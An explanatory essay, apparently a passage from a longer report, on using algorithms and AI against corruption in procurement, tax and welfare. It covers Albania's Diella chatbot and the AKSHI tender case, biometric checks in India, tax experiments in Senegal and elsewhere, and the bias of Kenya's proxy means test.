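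Corruption can also move to the rules and thresholds. Whoever sets them can favour one firm in a thousand decisions without intervening in any of them, for example by requiring a certificate that only that firm holds. Publishing the decision trees, as Bovens and Zouridis proposed, would expose such a rule. But publication can also help officials cheat, as in Colombia, where they needed the formula to do so. Publication is safer where the inputs are hard to fake, such as a company's date of registration, than where they depend on an interviewer's word.

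Corruption can also occur when the state buys the system. A supplier who wins the contract by bribery may then write the rules, hold the administrators' passwords and become very hard to replace. The supplier pays the bribe once, before any citizen applies, and citizens never learn of it.

Any usable system also needs a way to correct mistakes, and whoever can reopen a case or switch the software off has the discretion that the clerk lost. Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* in 2019 on Zero Trust, a Chinese system that cross-checked government databases for signs of corruption among officials. It had helped catch 8,721 officials since 2012, but some local governments had stopped using it. China is an authoritarian state with high reported trust, and its leaders had launched a national campaign against corruption, yet officials under scrutiny could still get rid of the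 tool.

Finally, someone who cannot change a decision can still make money from access to the records. An insider can warn a firm about an inspection, leak a rival's bid or sell personal data. In April 2021 Albanian media published a database, attributed to the governing Socialist Party, with the identity numbers, workplaces and presumed voting preferences of about 910,000 people in Tirana. The party said its volunteers had gathered the information door to door. Many Albanians suspected the data came from state systems.

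### Diella and the agency that built it

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a chatbot called Diella as a minister that would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025). He said tenders would become "100% free of corruption", according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025). Diella began in January 2025 on e-Albania, the portal through which Albanians obtain public documents. It was built by the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs much of the state's digital infrastructure.

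On 18 September Diella appeared on the screens of parliament as an avatar in traditional dress and described itself as "not here to replace people, but to help them", as Semini (2025) reported in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. But a decree the next day made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual Ministry", in effect adding a procurement project to his own duties. AlgorithmWatch concluded in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was not really part of the government.

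As far as the public record shows, Diella has not awarded any tenders. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) described monitoring purchases and evaluating bids as tasks that Rama said Diella would eventually perform. The government had promised that the decisions would be auditable but had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. On 17 November Rama presented a new model in which a central purchasing body buys on behalf of ministries. Technology would support every step, but people would still make the decisions, according to the government's Media and Information Agency in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. A second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella in procurement, as Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* for the public broadcaster. Officials will therefore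 still choose the winners, which is sensible but far from the original promise.

In December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution body for corruption and organised crime, took action against eight people. AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, went under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders, and they accuse two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of directing the group, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The suspects also include a deputy director for crime investigation in the Tirana police.

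The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network described the alleged methods in *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings, BIRN* (Tirana Times, 2025). Officials set the price ceiling for a contract by averaging estimates from several companies. The same companies then bid, so they had reason to give high estimates. Officials also demanded security clearances for work that involved no classified information, which shut out rivals who lacked them.

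One such rival, Gerond Meçe, offered lower prices and repeatedly appealed. On 12 August 2025, a month before Rama announced the new minister, men posing as investigators abducted him, threatened him and made him withdraw his appeals. Agasi's firm, EA Solutions, reported revenue of 242.4 million lek (about €2.4 million), more than 95% of it profit, in its first three and a half months. Prosecutors suspect that Agasi set it up only to receive money from Beqiraj's company.

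A hypothetical tender shows why an automatic award would not have stopped this. A job costs €1 million to do. Three friendly firms estimate €2.8 million, €3 million and €3.2 million, so the ceiling is set at €3 million. An outsider bids €1.3 million, but the rules exclude it because it lacks a clearance. The program then picks the lowest remaining bid, €2.9 million. It has followed its instructions, and the state pays nearly three times what the job costs. The fraud is in the estimates and the entry conditions, so automating the choice among the final bids only makes the result look cleaner.

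The case is unfinished, and the suspects are presumed innocent. It concerns 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about 5.9 billion lek, or €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). The ceiling is the most the contracts could have cost, not an estimate of the loss. French police arrested Beqiraj on 24 July 2026, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power station. Albanian police caught Agasi in Durrës on 26 August. A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeal court later overturned part of the order.

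Investigators allege that the agency's former head received €200,000, "wine boxes" full of banknotes and the benefit of three properties, Alfapress reported in *"Wine boxes" filled with 100, 200 and 500 euro banknotes*. In mid-August prosecutors had charged the two officials but had not yet indicted anyone, according to IntelliNews. The latest reported step is a hearing before the special appeal court on Agasi's detention, which BalkanWeb covered in *Dosja “AKSHI”/ Apeli i Posaçëm mbyll seancën për Ergys Agasin*.

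The contract for Diella is not among the suspect tenders, so the case is no evidence that anyone tampered with the assistant. The allegations concern the institution around it. In an office that EA Solutions used, investigators found programmers working on the State Police's case registry, and the programmers said they worked for Beqiraj's company. Prosecutors also allege that Agasi obtained data from phones that police technicians had unlocked, according to *Dosja e SPAK për Ergys Agasin, zbardhen detaje* (2026). If so, a private businessman obtained records that the state had collected for criminal investigations.

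Software could still help Albania's buyers by comparing price ceilings with what other countries pay, or by flagging clearance requirements for unclassified work. These checks would catch several of the alleged tricks, but only if the warnings go to someone the agency's managers do not control.

### Two identity checks in India

Much welfare corruption consists of officials or dealers keeping benefits meant for someone else. Economists call the share lost this way leakage. Biometric checks make this theft harder because a dishonest official cannot easily supply a stranger's fingerprint. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested such checks in two Indian states, persuading each state's government to introduce them first in randomly chosen subdistricts. They reported the results in *Building State Capacity* (2016) and *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*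 (2020).

| | Andhra Pradesh, 2010–2012 | Jharkhand, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Programme | Wages for public employment; pensions | Subsidised food from ration shops |
| Scale | 157 subdistricts, 19 million people | 132 subdistricts, 15 million beneficiaries |
| Subdistricts with the new check | 112 | 87 |
| Treatment of people without the biometric ID | Officials could go on paying them | Little or no food, with limited exceptions |
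| Effect on leakage | Wage leakage fell by 12.7 percentage points, from 30.7% | No reduction from the check alone |
| Effect on genuine claimants | No loss of access | 10% less food by value for households with no registered ID |

Leakage here is the gap between official payment records and what households said they had received. In Andhra Pradesh, workers' weekly earnings from the scheme rose by about 24% while the government spent no more, so the extra money had previously not reached them. Collecting a payment also took 22 minutes less. After two years, only about half of payments in the treated subdistricts went through the biometric check, and the state imposed no penalty for the rest.

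The reform also moved payments from local post offices to banks and their contractors, which hired staff in the villages to hand out the cash. The randomisation could not separate the effects of the two changes, but the study's further analysis suggests that the new organisation made payments quicker and the fingerprint check reduced theft. A government that buys the fingerprint readers alone may get only part of the benefit.

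In Jharkhand, the fingerprint check addressed the wrong fraud. Shopkeepers mostly stole by handing over less grain than they recorded, and a fingerprint proves that a customer came to the shop, not how much grain she received. The 10% loss fell on the 23% of households that had not linked an identity number to their ration card, which were mostly poorer than the rest.

In 2017 the state also cut each shop's deliveries by the amount of grain that its electronic records showed it should still have in stock. Leakage fell sharply, but many shopkeepers had already sold that grain and passed some of the shortfall on to customers. Between about a fifth and a third of what the state saved was food that households would otherwise have received. After complaints, the government suspended the policy within months. The cuts reached all areas at about the same time, so their effects are less certain than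 those of the check.

Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand used much the same technology, but in Andhra Pradesh the burden of proof fell on the official who claimed to have paid, while in Jharkhand it fell on the hungry person at the counter. A ministry that reports only the money it has saved cannot tell these outcomes apart, because excluding a real claimant and removing a nonexistent one both count as savings.

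The Andhra Pradesh government nearly abandoned the cards. Local politicians and officials who had lost income passed complaints upward, while the beneficiaries, who overwhelmingly preferred the new system, had no way to do the same. The researchers' survey helped persuade ministers to keep the cards.

### Who runs the anti-corruption tool

Rama's project is "top-down" in the classification used by *The promise and perils of using artificial intelligence to fight corruption* (2022), by Nils Köbis, Christopher Starke and Iyad Rahwan. Governments run top-down tools to watch officials, contractors or citizens, while citizens, journalists and campaign groups run "bottom-up" tools to watch the government.

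Brazil's Alice is a top-down tool. The office of the Comptroller General built it, and auditors at the Federal Court of Accounts, which checks federal spending, have also used it since about 2017. Every day it scans new tender notices for suspicious terms, such as conditions that restrict competition, and emails warnings to auditors, who decide whether to question the purchase, often before anyone has signed a contract. The design avoids a weakness in Albania's plan because the auditors do not work for the agencies making the purchases.

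Dozorro, a Ukrainian project that monitors public tenders, is run by the national branch of the anti-corruption group Transparency International. It was a response to deep distrust. In a 2018 Gallup poll, only 9% of Ukrainians said they had confidence in their government. The branch asked experts to judge some 3,500 tenders and trained a model on their answers. Activists investigate the tenders that the model flags as risky and complain to the buyer, the state auditors or the police. Dozorro depends on Prozorro, the state's electronic procurement system, which publishes bids and contracts for anyone to download.

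Top-down tools have better data and the power to act on it, but Köbis and colleagues warn that a corrupt leadership can aim them at its rivals. Bottom-up tools depend less on honest leaders, but they need published data, and their operators can only ask for action. A government can deprive such a tool of data without banning it, for example by classifying contracts as secret. Prosecutors allege that AKSHI classified contracts to limit competition, which would also have hidden them from outside monitors.

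The philosophers Emanuela Ceva and María Carolina Jiménez raise a different objection in *Automating anticorruption?* (2022). On their view, officeholders owe one another and the public an account of how they use their powers, and should feel responsible for keeping their institution sound, so corruption is more than a breach of law that a detector can spot. Machine learning can weaken both this accountability and this sense of responsibility, because officials cannot explain a decision that rests on an opaque score, and they may stop looking out for corruption once they regard detecting it as the system's job.

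Suppose a procurement officer notices that three competing bidders share an address. Before automation, she would have had to decide whether to speak up. Now she may assume that the software would have flagged it, and if nobody programmed it to compare addresses, the fraud goes through.

The worry that automated detection makes officials less watchful is strongest where they took their duty seriously to begin with. In an office where the manager shares in the bribes, a junior official who speaks up risks her job, and an automatic warning may give her a safe reason to raise the matter. Ceva and Jiménez accept the tools but want agencies to use them in ways that help officials answer for their work. Their argument is philosophical, so it cannot show whether officials do become less watchful.

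### What a partial gain is worth

Defenders of automation can accept all of this and still argue, with good reason, that the people who used to pay the clerk are better off. *Exploiting the Poor* (Justesen and Bjørnskov, 2014) used Afrobarometer data from 18 African countries and found that poorer people were more likely to have paid bribes, probably because they depend more on public services. A labourer in Andhra Pradesh benefits from receiving wages in full, whatever happens in the state capital.

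*Corruption* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) also gives a theoretical reason to prefer one corrupt office to several. Suppose 100 traders need a licence, which is worth $1 to the first, $2 to the second and so on up to $100. A single corrupt office earns most by charging about $50, and about 50 traders pay. If two officials must sign and each sets his own price, each ignores the bribes the other loses when a higher price drives traders away, so each asks for about $33. A licence then takes about $67 in bribes, and only about 33 traders get one. If software replaces one of the two officials, each trader pays less and more traders get a licence, even if the remaining official is just as greedy.

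Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron documented a similar displacement on the roads of Aceh, Indonesia, in *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (2009). Their observers rode with lorry drivers on 304 trips in 2005 and 2006 and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments, mostly at military and police checkpoints. When the government withdrew troops under a peace agreement, many checkpoints disappeared, but officers at the remaining ones charged more, which offset part of the drivers' savings. This kind of displacement reduces the gain from automating one step in a process but does not eliminate it.

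Unlike bribes, inflated contracts take money from taxpayers who never meet the person who took it. If the whole €59 million in the Albanian case had been stolen, which nobody alleges, the loss would be about €25 per resident, and a family can easily lose that much in one visit to a corrupt office. The harm an outsider could do with the police's case files cannot be priced in the same way.

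## Tax: when formulas beat officials and when they do not

Senegal's tax administration has tried formulas for valuing property and for choosing which firms to audit. In randomised experiments, researchers compared each formula with the administration's own staff. The property formula was much more accurate than officials, but the audit formula chose firms less well than inspectors did. Because both trials took place in the same agency, the contrast helps to show what a formula needs to improve on an official.

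### Valuing property in Dakar

Property owners in Senegal owe a yearly tax on the rent that their property earns or could earn. The rate is 8.6%, but people who live in their own property pay 3.6% on the first 1.5 million CFA francs (about $2,700) of rental value. An owner living in a villa that could earn 20 million francs a year owes about 1.65 million francs, or 8.2% of the rental value. If an official puts the rental value at 4.6 million francs, she pays about 320,000 francs, or 1.6% of the actual rental value.

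Mistakes of this size are easy to make because the administration knows very little about rents. Most tenancies in Dakar are informal, and officials found a written contract for only 2.6% of them. They used to value property by talking to the occupants and then using their own judgement.

Between 2021 and 2023 the administration carried out its first digital property census in the capital region. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus Algorithms*, used it as an experiment in 94 neighbourhoods with more than 41,600 properties. In 47 neighbourhoods, chosen at random, officials went on using their judgement. In the other 47, they entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of cladding, and software calculated a value that they could not see. The formula was:

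ln(rental value) = a + b × ln(built area) + c × floors + the effects of the features + a neighbourhood effect

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so a good neighbourhood raises every value in it by the same percentage. The built area came from satellite images. To set the weights, the researchers hired licensed assessors, at ten times an official's daily pay, to value 4,916 properties. They also tested a version that left out the 18 features and so needed nothing from the officials.

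They then compared each method with professional valuations of 2,289 properties. The officials' figures were off by about 8.5 million francs on average. The formula with their entries cut this error by 45%, and the shorter formula cut it by 56%. The bills changed accordingly:

| Who or what set the value | Median tax rate, cheapest fifth of properties | Median tax rate, most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|
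| Professional assessors (the rate the law intends) | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Officials | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Formula with officials' entries | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Formula without officials' entries | 5.4% | 6.6% |

When officials used their own judgement, a tax that should fall more heavily on expensive property fell more heavily on cheap property. Officials also gave owners of similar properties very different bills. Which official visited explained 34% of the variation in the size of the error, compared with 9% under the formula that used officials' entries.

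The shorter formula did better in the field, although it used less information, because officials often recorded the features wrongly. They had the most trouble with the type of cladding, which had six categories. As far as anyone knows, these were honest mistakes, but a corrupt official could falsify the same entries, as happened with Colombia's poverty scores. A formula that relies on maps and satellite images is more accurate and harder to cheat.

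The benchmark is the weakest part of the design, because the assessors supplied both the training data and the standard of accuracy. If they share a bias, the formula will repeat it and still score well. Only one assessor valued each property, so the researchers could not measure how far assessors disagree. When they recalibrated the formula on values that owners and tenants reported in surveys, it became much less precise but still beat the officials, although the advantage was statistically clear only for the median error.

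### Why the officials undervalued villas

Officials undervalued expensive property even when nobody could bribe them. To test whether owners had paid for low valuations, the researchers showed 166 of the officials photographs of a cheap and an expensive property and asked what each would rent for. On average, they valued the expensive property at 31% of its true value. Their answers implied a tax rate of 1.8% for such property, almost exactly the rate the census had produced.

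The officials also did not favour owners they had met. In the most expensive fifth of properties, the median valuation was 31% of the true value when the official had met the owner and 20% when they had not. If owners had been bribing officials for lower valuations, meeting the official should have lowered the valuation. Only 1% of owners said anyone had asked them for a bribe at any stage of the tax process.

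The simpler explanation is that the officials did not know what expensive property is worth. They were temporary workers with four days of training. About half were tenants, whose rents were on average in the bottom 5% of the market. Their sympathies also affected their valuations. They valued the same photographed property 31% lower when told that its owner was retired, and 42% of them disagreed that it was fair for retired owners to pay the tax at all.

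Better staff management would not easily have closed the gap. Neither a fact sheet on property values nor field experience improved the officials' estimates. The administration would have had to dismiss the least accurate 39% of officials for the rest to do about as well as the formula that used officials' entries, and it had no good way to identify those officials in advance.

It is unclear how far this result applies to more corrupt tax offices. The officials in Dakar collected no money, and their supervisors were in the field with them every day. Knebelmann and colleagues cite research from Punjab, in Pakistan, where 76% of households thought tax collectors solicited bribes. Low valuations there probably reflect bribery as well as ignorance. A formula could therefore recover more revenue, but it would also threaten more people's incomes.

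Officials kept one advantage, at the bottom of the market. In the cheapest fifth of properties, they typically valued a property at 83% of its true value, while the formulas valued it at about 124%. The formulas use no information about the inside of a home, so they tend to pull the values of unusual properties towards the average, which overcharges the owners least able to pay. The formulas' errors were still smaller than the officials' in this group, but they were in the more harmful direction.

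Knebelmann and colleagues therefore suggest an alternative in which officials value the cheapest fifth of homes and the shorter formula is used for the rest. The administration would have to predict which homes are the cheapest, and the prediction would miss 17% of them. Owners of the missed homes would pay too much and would need somewhere to complain.

### Whether taxpayers accept the formula

In 2025 the researchers showed 3,958 property owners short descriptions of the two methods and asked which they preferred. The formula was chosen by 50.3% for the region as a whole and by 44.5% for their own property. The share was 37% among owners in the cheapest fifth and 58% in the most expensive fifth, although owners of expensive property lose most from accurate valuation. The choices of owners of cheap homes were closer to their own interest, since officials tend to undervalue such homes slightly.

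About three-quarters of owners thought the formula was less prone to corruption, but of eight possible advantages, this one had the weakest link with preferring the formula. Owners who expected the formula to produce the lowest bill were the most likely to prefer it. Many owners evidently agree that a machine cannot take a bribe but still want a person to value their home.

The researchers also tested whether the valuation method affects willingness to pay. They asked each owner how likely they were to pay a hypothetical tax bill for the following year. They randomly varied whether the bill was close to what the owner really owed or half of that, and whether the valuation came from the formula or an official, using all four combinations.

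Halving the bill raised willingness to pay by 10.2 percentage points, while using the formula raised it by 1.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The interviewers then explained that officials very often give similar properties different bills, while the formula very often gives them the same bill. When they asked again, the formula's advantage was 2.9 points, still weak evidence by the usual statistical standards.

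Owners had nothing at stake when they answered questions about a hypothetical bill, and the explanation mentioned only the formula's main strength. An owner of a cheap home might have answered differently if told that the formula tends to overvalue homes like hers. Payments on the real bills provide a check on these answers. The administration billed owners in the formula neighbourhoods using the shorter formula, which assessed 68% more tax than officials' judgement did, but payments were only 15% higher. Only about a quarter of owners paid anything.

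Only about 4% of properties generated a visit, complaint or appeal to the tax office. The rate was 1.3 percentage points higher where the formula set the bills, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the size of the bill. Owners seem to object to paying more, however the bill is calculated. Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that the government need not expect a backlash. That is reasonable about the method, but an accurate formula raises bills most for owners of expensive property, who are also likely to have the most political influence.

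### Choosing firms to audit

A formula seems at least as well suited to choosing which firms to audit, since an inspector who picks his own cases can spare a friend or harass a rival. In the second experiment, inspectors chose half of the cases in Senegal's annual audit programme, and the other half were selected by risk score.

*How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the experiment. The score counts two kinds of warning sign. Discrepancies are conflicts between a firm's tax return and what others report about it, such as a trader declaring sales of 50 million francs when customs recorded 80 million in imports. Anomalies are returns that look odd beside those of similar firms, such as one showing an unusually low profit margin. The administration drew on customs files, records of treasury payments to suppliers, and lists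 of purchases that other firms had attached to their value added tax (VAT) returns.

Inspectors evidently used different criteria from the formula. EDI (2018), a research programme on institutions and development, gave early figures for 779 firms listed for desk audits, which are lighter checks that inspectors do from the office. Firms picked by the formula had an average risk score of 95, compared with 33 for those picked by inspectors and 25 for those chosen at random. Only 33 firms were picked by both the formula and the inspectors.

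*Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits selected by the formula were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by officials, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. Surveys of audited taxpayers and inspectors showed that the formula had not reduced corruption.

The size of the shortfall differs between published versions. Two earlier abstracts of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, including the first summary for the Centre for Economic Policy Research (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), put it at 89%. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Brockmeyer, 2024) had reported similar amounts of evasion from both methods. The 47% figure is the most recent, and two World Bank reviewers, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), reproduced every main table and figure in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*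 from the original data. Their check shows that the calculations run correctly, but the amount could still depend on how the researchers measure evasion. In every version since 2024, inspectors' choices were more likely than the formula's to lead to an audit, and in none did the formula find more evasion.

Part of the shortfall probably comes from audits that were never carried out, since these detect nothing. If completed audits detected the same amount on average under both methods, the 17-point gap in completion could explain the whole 47% shortfall only if inspectors completed no more than about 36% of the audits they had chosen themselves. If they completed more, the formula's firms must also have yielded less when audited.

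To see whether a better formula would have worked better, the researchers tested a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random part of the data. They estimated that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

### What made the difference

In Dakar, the researchers could pay for correct data on rents, because a trained assessor can estimate a house's rent by looking at it and the owner cannot hide the house. Evasion, by contrast, comes to light only if an inspector audits the firm, finds the missing income and records it. Past audits therefore describe only the firms that inspectors thought worth auditing. If inspectors have never audited pharmacies, a model cannot learn from the records whether pharmacies cheat. Senegal's administration based its risk score on international practice about what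 looks suspicious, not on known evasion.

One remedy is to audit some taxpayers at random. Pakistan did this from 2013, after taxpayers went to court over the secret criteria the revenue authority used to choose whom to audit. While the cases were pending, the authority picked names by computer in public ballots, with taxpayers' representatives watching. The ballots were a response to distrust and also produced unusually good data.

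Lacoste and Farooq (2026), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, trained several kinds of model on Pakistani income tax returns from years with random audits. They simulated how the models would have selected taxpayers in other years, when the tax authority had targeted some or all of its audits. The authority's actual programme lost almost 173,000 rupees ($1,700) in net revenue per audit, while the best selection would have gained about 285,000 rupees ($2,800).

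These gains exist only in a simulation, and Senegal's experience suggests that inspectors might not have carried out all the audits. The authority would also have had to collect the money. Michael Best's *A Bird in the Hand* reports that a nationwide programme of random audits in Pakistan detected unpaid tax in one case in three, but the authority recovered only 22% of the amount. Best also found no evidence that firms responded to a change in the probability of an audit. Lacoste and Farooq recommend choosing which taxpayers to audit for the long-run deterrent effect rather than for the money recovered at once. If Best's result holds for the taxpayers they studied, audits chosen this way would have little deterrent effect.

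Good records matter as much as known outcomes. Italy has far more complete tax records than Senegal. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the returns and past audits of Italian sole traders, correcting for how inspectors had chosen whom to audit. They estimated that replacing the least productive 10% of audits with audits chosen by the model would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. This too was not a trial, but it suggests that the poor result in Senegal was not inevitable.

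Senegal's audit score depended on records kept by firms, customs and the treasury. A discrepancy between two records may indicate evasion or just a mistyped taxpayer number, and a trader who deals only in cash creates few records to compare. By contrast, a building's size and neighbourhood, which any satellite image or map shows, account for most of the variation in Dakar's property values.

The officials also differed in what they knew. The temporary workers in Dakar knew less than was in the formula's data. The audit inspectors were career staff who may have known things that were not in the database, such as which importer had just built a warehouse or whose accountant had a bad reputation. The researchers give the inspectors' expertise as one reason for the result. An inspector's local ties can also lead to corruption. The EU Tax Observatory's *Research roundup* summarises a study of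 six Chinese provinces in which centralising tax audits reduced local influence and improved audit quality but sacrificed local knowledge. A government therefore has to judge whether its inspectors' local knowledge outweighs the harm from favouritism.

An experiment at the environmental enforcement agency (OEFA) in Peru, a low-trust state, shows how much such knowledge can matter even in routine office work. In 2023 OEFA had a backlog of cases against firms, and each case lapses if the agency does not finish it within nine months, or twelve with an extension. Managers had always assigned cases to legal analysts. The agency built an algorithm to do it instead, aiming to balance workloads and put urgent cases first.

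Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, followed 1,405 cases handled by 95 analysts. Randomly chosen analysts received their case lists from an algorithm, and the rest received them from their managers. Analysts assigned cases by managers finished about 40% on time, and those assigned cases by the algorithm finished about 5 percentage points fewer. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, while the algorithm used no information about who wrote well or knew the mining industry. When OEFA ran the algorithm in June 2023, the agency had not hired 34 of the 104 analysts on its list.

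The researchers also attached suggested completion dates to some cases at random. These dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, mostly for cases that managers had assigned. Automation therefore helped when it gave people information, but did harm when it replaced judgement that its designers could not put into data. Fines and appeals were the same whether managers or the algorithm assigned the cases. If managers had been steering favoured firms to lenient analysts, the algorithm should have changed the fines, although the experiment could have missed rare favours.

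Finally, a formula's output has no effect until somebody acts on it. In Dakar, the administration could print the calculated value on the bill. In the audit experiment, inspectors had to open the case and question the firm, and they did so less often when they had not chosen the case themselves. They may have put their own cases first when time ran short. Hostility to the technology is probably not the main reason, since 80% of the inspectors favoured data-driven selection.

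Electronic filing removes a meeting with an official rather than an official's judgement. In Tajikistan, an authoritarian state, firms usually handed their tax declarations to an official in person. In an experiment described in *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption* (2022), Oyebola Okunogbe and Victor Pouliquen, who also worked on the Dakar study, helped a randomly chosen group of firms there to start filing online. Firms that did so spent about five fewer hours a month on their taxes. On average, taxes and bribes did not change significantly, but the average combined two opposite effects.

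Online filing doubled the tax paid by firms that had probably been evading, most likely because it disrupted their arrangements with officials. Firms that had probably been honest paid fewer bribes and also paid less tax, which suggests that officials had been overcharging them. Online filing thus reduced both collusion and extortion without using a formula to assess firms. A World Bank review, *The Promise and Limitations of Information Technology for Tax Mobilization*, stresses that tax administrations need complementary reforms to get results from technology.

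The formulas in Senegal were simple, a regression and a tally of warning signs, and the random forest is an old method. None of these experiments tested more capable AI, which could now ease the shortage of data by reading paper invoices and contracts that nobody has entered into a database. Such AI would not by itself reveal what a firm never wrote down or make an inspector open a file.

### What the experiments measured about trust

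None of these findings shows whether people came to trust the tax office more or less. EDI planned to ask taxpayers in the audit experiment about fairness and corruption, but the published summaries report only on corruption. Farooq (2025) argues in *Tax Audits as Signals*, a study of Pakistan, that taxpayers learn from an audit how capable the state is. A firm may conclude that the state is competent if a formula selects it for good reason, or incompetent if it is audited because of a mistyped number. The simulated revenue gains don't account for either effect.

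The nearest thing to evidence on trust comes from Dakar, where neighbourhoods were randomly assigned to one method of setting bills or the other. Researchers interviewed owners in 2018, before the main census, and again in 2025, after it. In 2025, owners in neighbourhoods where the formula had set the bills were no more or less likely to prefer it than owners elsewhere, though they may not have known which method produced their bill. Asking about trust in the tax administration in both rounds would have shown whether fairer bills increase it.

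## Welfare: how a model that estimates poverty misjudges the poor

The property formulas in Dakar tended to overvalue the cheapest homes. Welfare agencies that estimate poverty from similar clues also tend to overestimate the means of the poorest families, who can lose food or medical care as a result.

Agencies estimate poverty because they lack income records. In Kenya, only 17% of workers have payslips, and the rest work informally, without reliable records of their earnings, according to The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026). A government that wants to charge people what they can afford, or to help only the poor, can ask people their income, but they have a reason to understate it. It can ask village leaders who is poor, but they may favour their friends. Or it can use a proxy means test, which estimates poverty from visible traits. The World Bank economist Margaret Grosh helped formalise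 the method in the mid-1990s, and governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America now use it.

### From household traits to an income

Statisticians start with a survey that records the traits of several thousand households and what each of them consumes. They usually predict consumption because people report their spending more reliably than their earnings. The standard model is a linear regression:

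ln(consumption per person) = a + b₁ × trait₁ + b₂ × trait₂ + … + error

A trait such as owning a radio counts as 1 if the household has it and 0 if not. The weights (b₁, b₂ and so on) are the values that best fit the survey. As in the Dakar formula, the logarithm lets each weight be read as an approximate percentage, so a weight of 0.08 on a radio would raise the estimate by about 8%. It also keeps a few very rich households from dominating the fit. For a household outside the survey, the software adds up the weights, leaves out the unknown error, and converts the sum back into money.

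The effect of an error depends on how the agency uses the estimate. Jordan ranks applicants for cash transfers and pays those ranked poorest, so a small error near the cut-off can cost a family the whole benefit. Kenya uses the estimate to set a charge for public health insurance. A household without a salary owes 2.75% of its estimated income, with a minimum of KSh 300 (about $2.30) a month (Africa Check, *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?*, allAfrica, 2026). Above that minimum, an error changes the bill in proportion.

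### Why the estimate is too high for the poorest

Two households with the same recorded traits get the same estimate, even if one has just lost its main earner. The estimate is roughly the average for households of that kind. The very poorest households are usually poor partly for reasons that their roof and furniture do not show, so the average is too high for them.

The size of the mistake depends on R-squared, the share of the variation in log consumption that the model explains. A household's true log consumption y equals the prediction p plus an error e.

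1. The regression chooses weights that leave the errors uncorrelated with the predictions. If households with high predictions tended to have positive errors, larger weights would have fitted the survey better.
2. The variance of y is therefore the variance of p plus the variance of e, and R-squared is the variance of p divided by the variance of y.
3. Because e is uncorrelated with p, the covariance of p and y equals the variance of p.
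4. The best straight line for the average prediction at each true level of consumption has a slope equal to the covariance of p and y divided by the variance of y. By steps 2 and 3, that slope is R-squared.

On average, a household's predicted distance from the mean is R-squared times its true distance. This is exact if the true and predicted values are jointly normal and a good approximation otherwise.

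Kenya's model for rural households has an R-squared of 0.46. If log consumption has a standard deviation of 0.6, a household two standard deviations below the mean is 1.2 log points below it and consumes about 30% as much as a typical household. On average, the model will place that household only 0.46 × 1.2 = 0.55 log points below the mean, at about 58% of typical consumption. The estimate is 0.65 log points too high, or about 1.9 times actual consumption, so a charge proportional to it would also be about 1.9 times the correct amount. With the urban model's R-squared of 0.66, the charge would be about 1.5 times the correct amount. A rural household equally far above the mean would pay about half of what it owes.

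Kenya's minimum charge changes the results for the very poorest households. The next table applies the same assumptions to rural households of equal size, with the typical household assumed to have KSh 20,000 a month. The last column shows the flat KSh 500 that informal workers who joined the previous scheme paid.

| Household (invented figures) | Monthly income | Correct charge | Typical charge from the model | Model's charge as share of income | Old flat fee as share of income |
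|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below the mean | KSh 6,000 | KSh 300 (minimum) | KSh 320 | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| One below | KSh 11,000 | KSh 300 | KSh 420 | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| At the mean | KSh 20,000 | KSh 550 | KSh 550 | 2.75% | 2.5% |
| One above | KSh 36,400 | KSh 1,000 | KSh 720 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Two above | KSh 66,400 | KSh 1,830 | KSh 960 | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The law prescribes an equal share of income above the minimum, but under the model the share falls as income rises. It falls less steeply than under the flat fee, which is the best argument for the model. These are only typical charges. Households with the same income have different traits, so their charges vary, and about one in six of those in the top row would be charged more than KSh 430.

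The designers cannot fix this by lowering every bill. A discount large enough to correct the 1.9-fold overcharge would leave the typical household paying about half of what it owes and the richest household in the table about a quarter. The fund would lose roughly half its revenue.

### Rebuilding Kenya's model

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) replaced the National Hospital Insurance Fund in October 2024, and registration is compulsory. The Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian spent more than ten months examining how the SHA sets premiums. The authority disclosed the formula and its 43 variables but not the weights, so Lighthouse Reports obtained the survey the authority had used, which covered 17,000 households in 2021. It fitted the same regression to 80% of the households, with separate models for urban and rural ones. It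 then predicted the consumption of the other 20% and compared its predictions with the consumption the statistics bureau had recorded.

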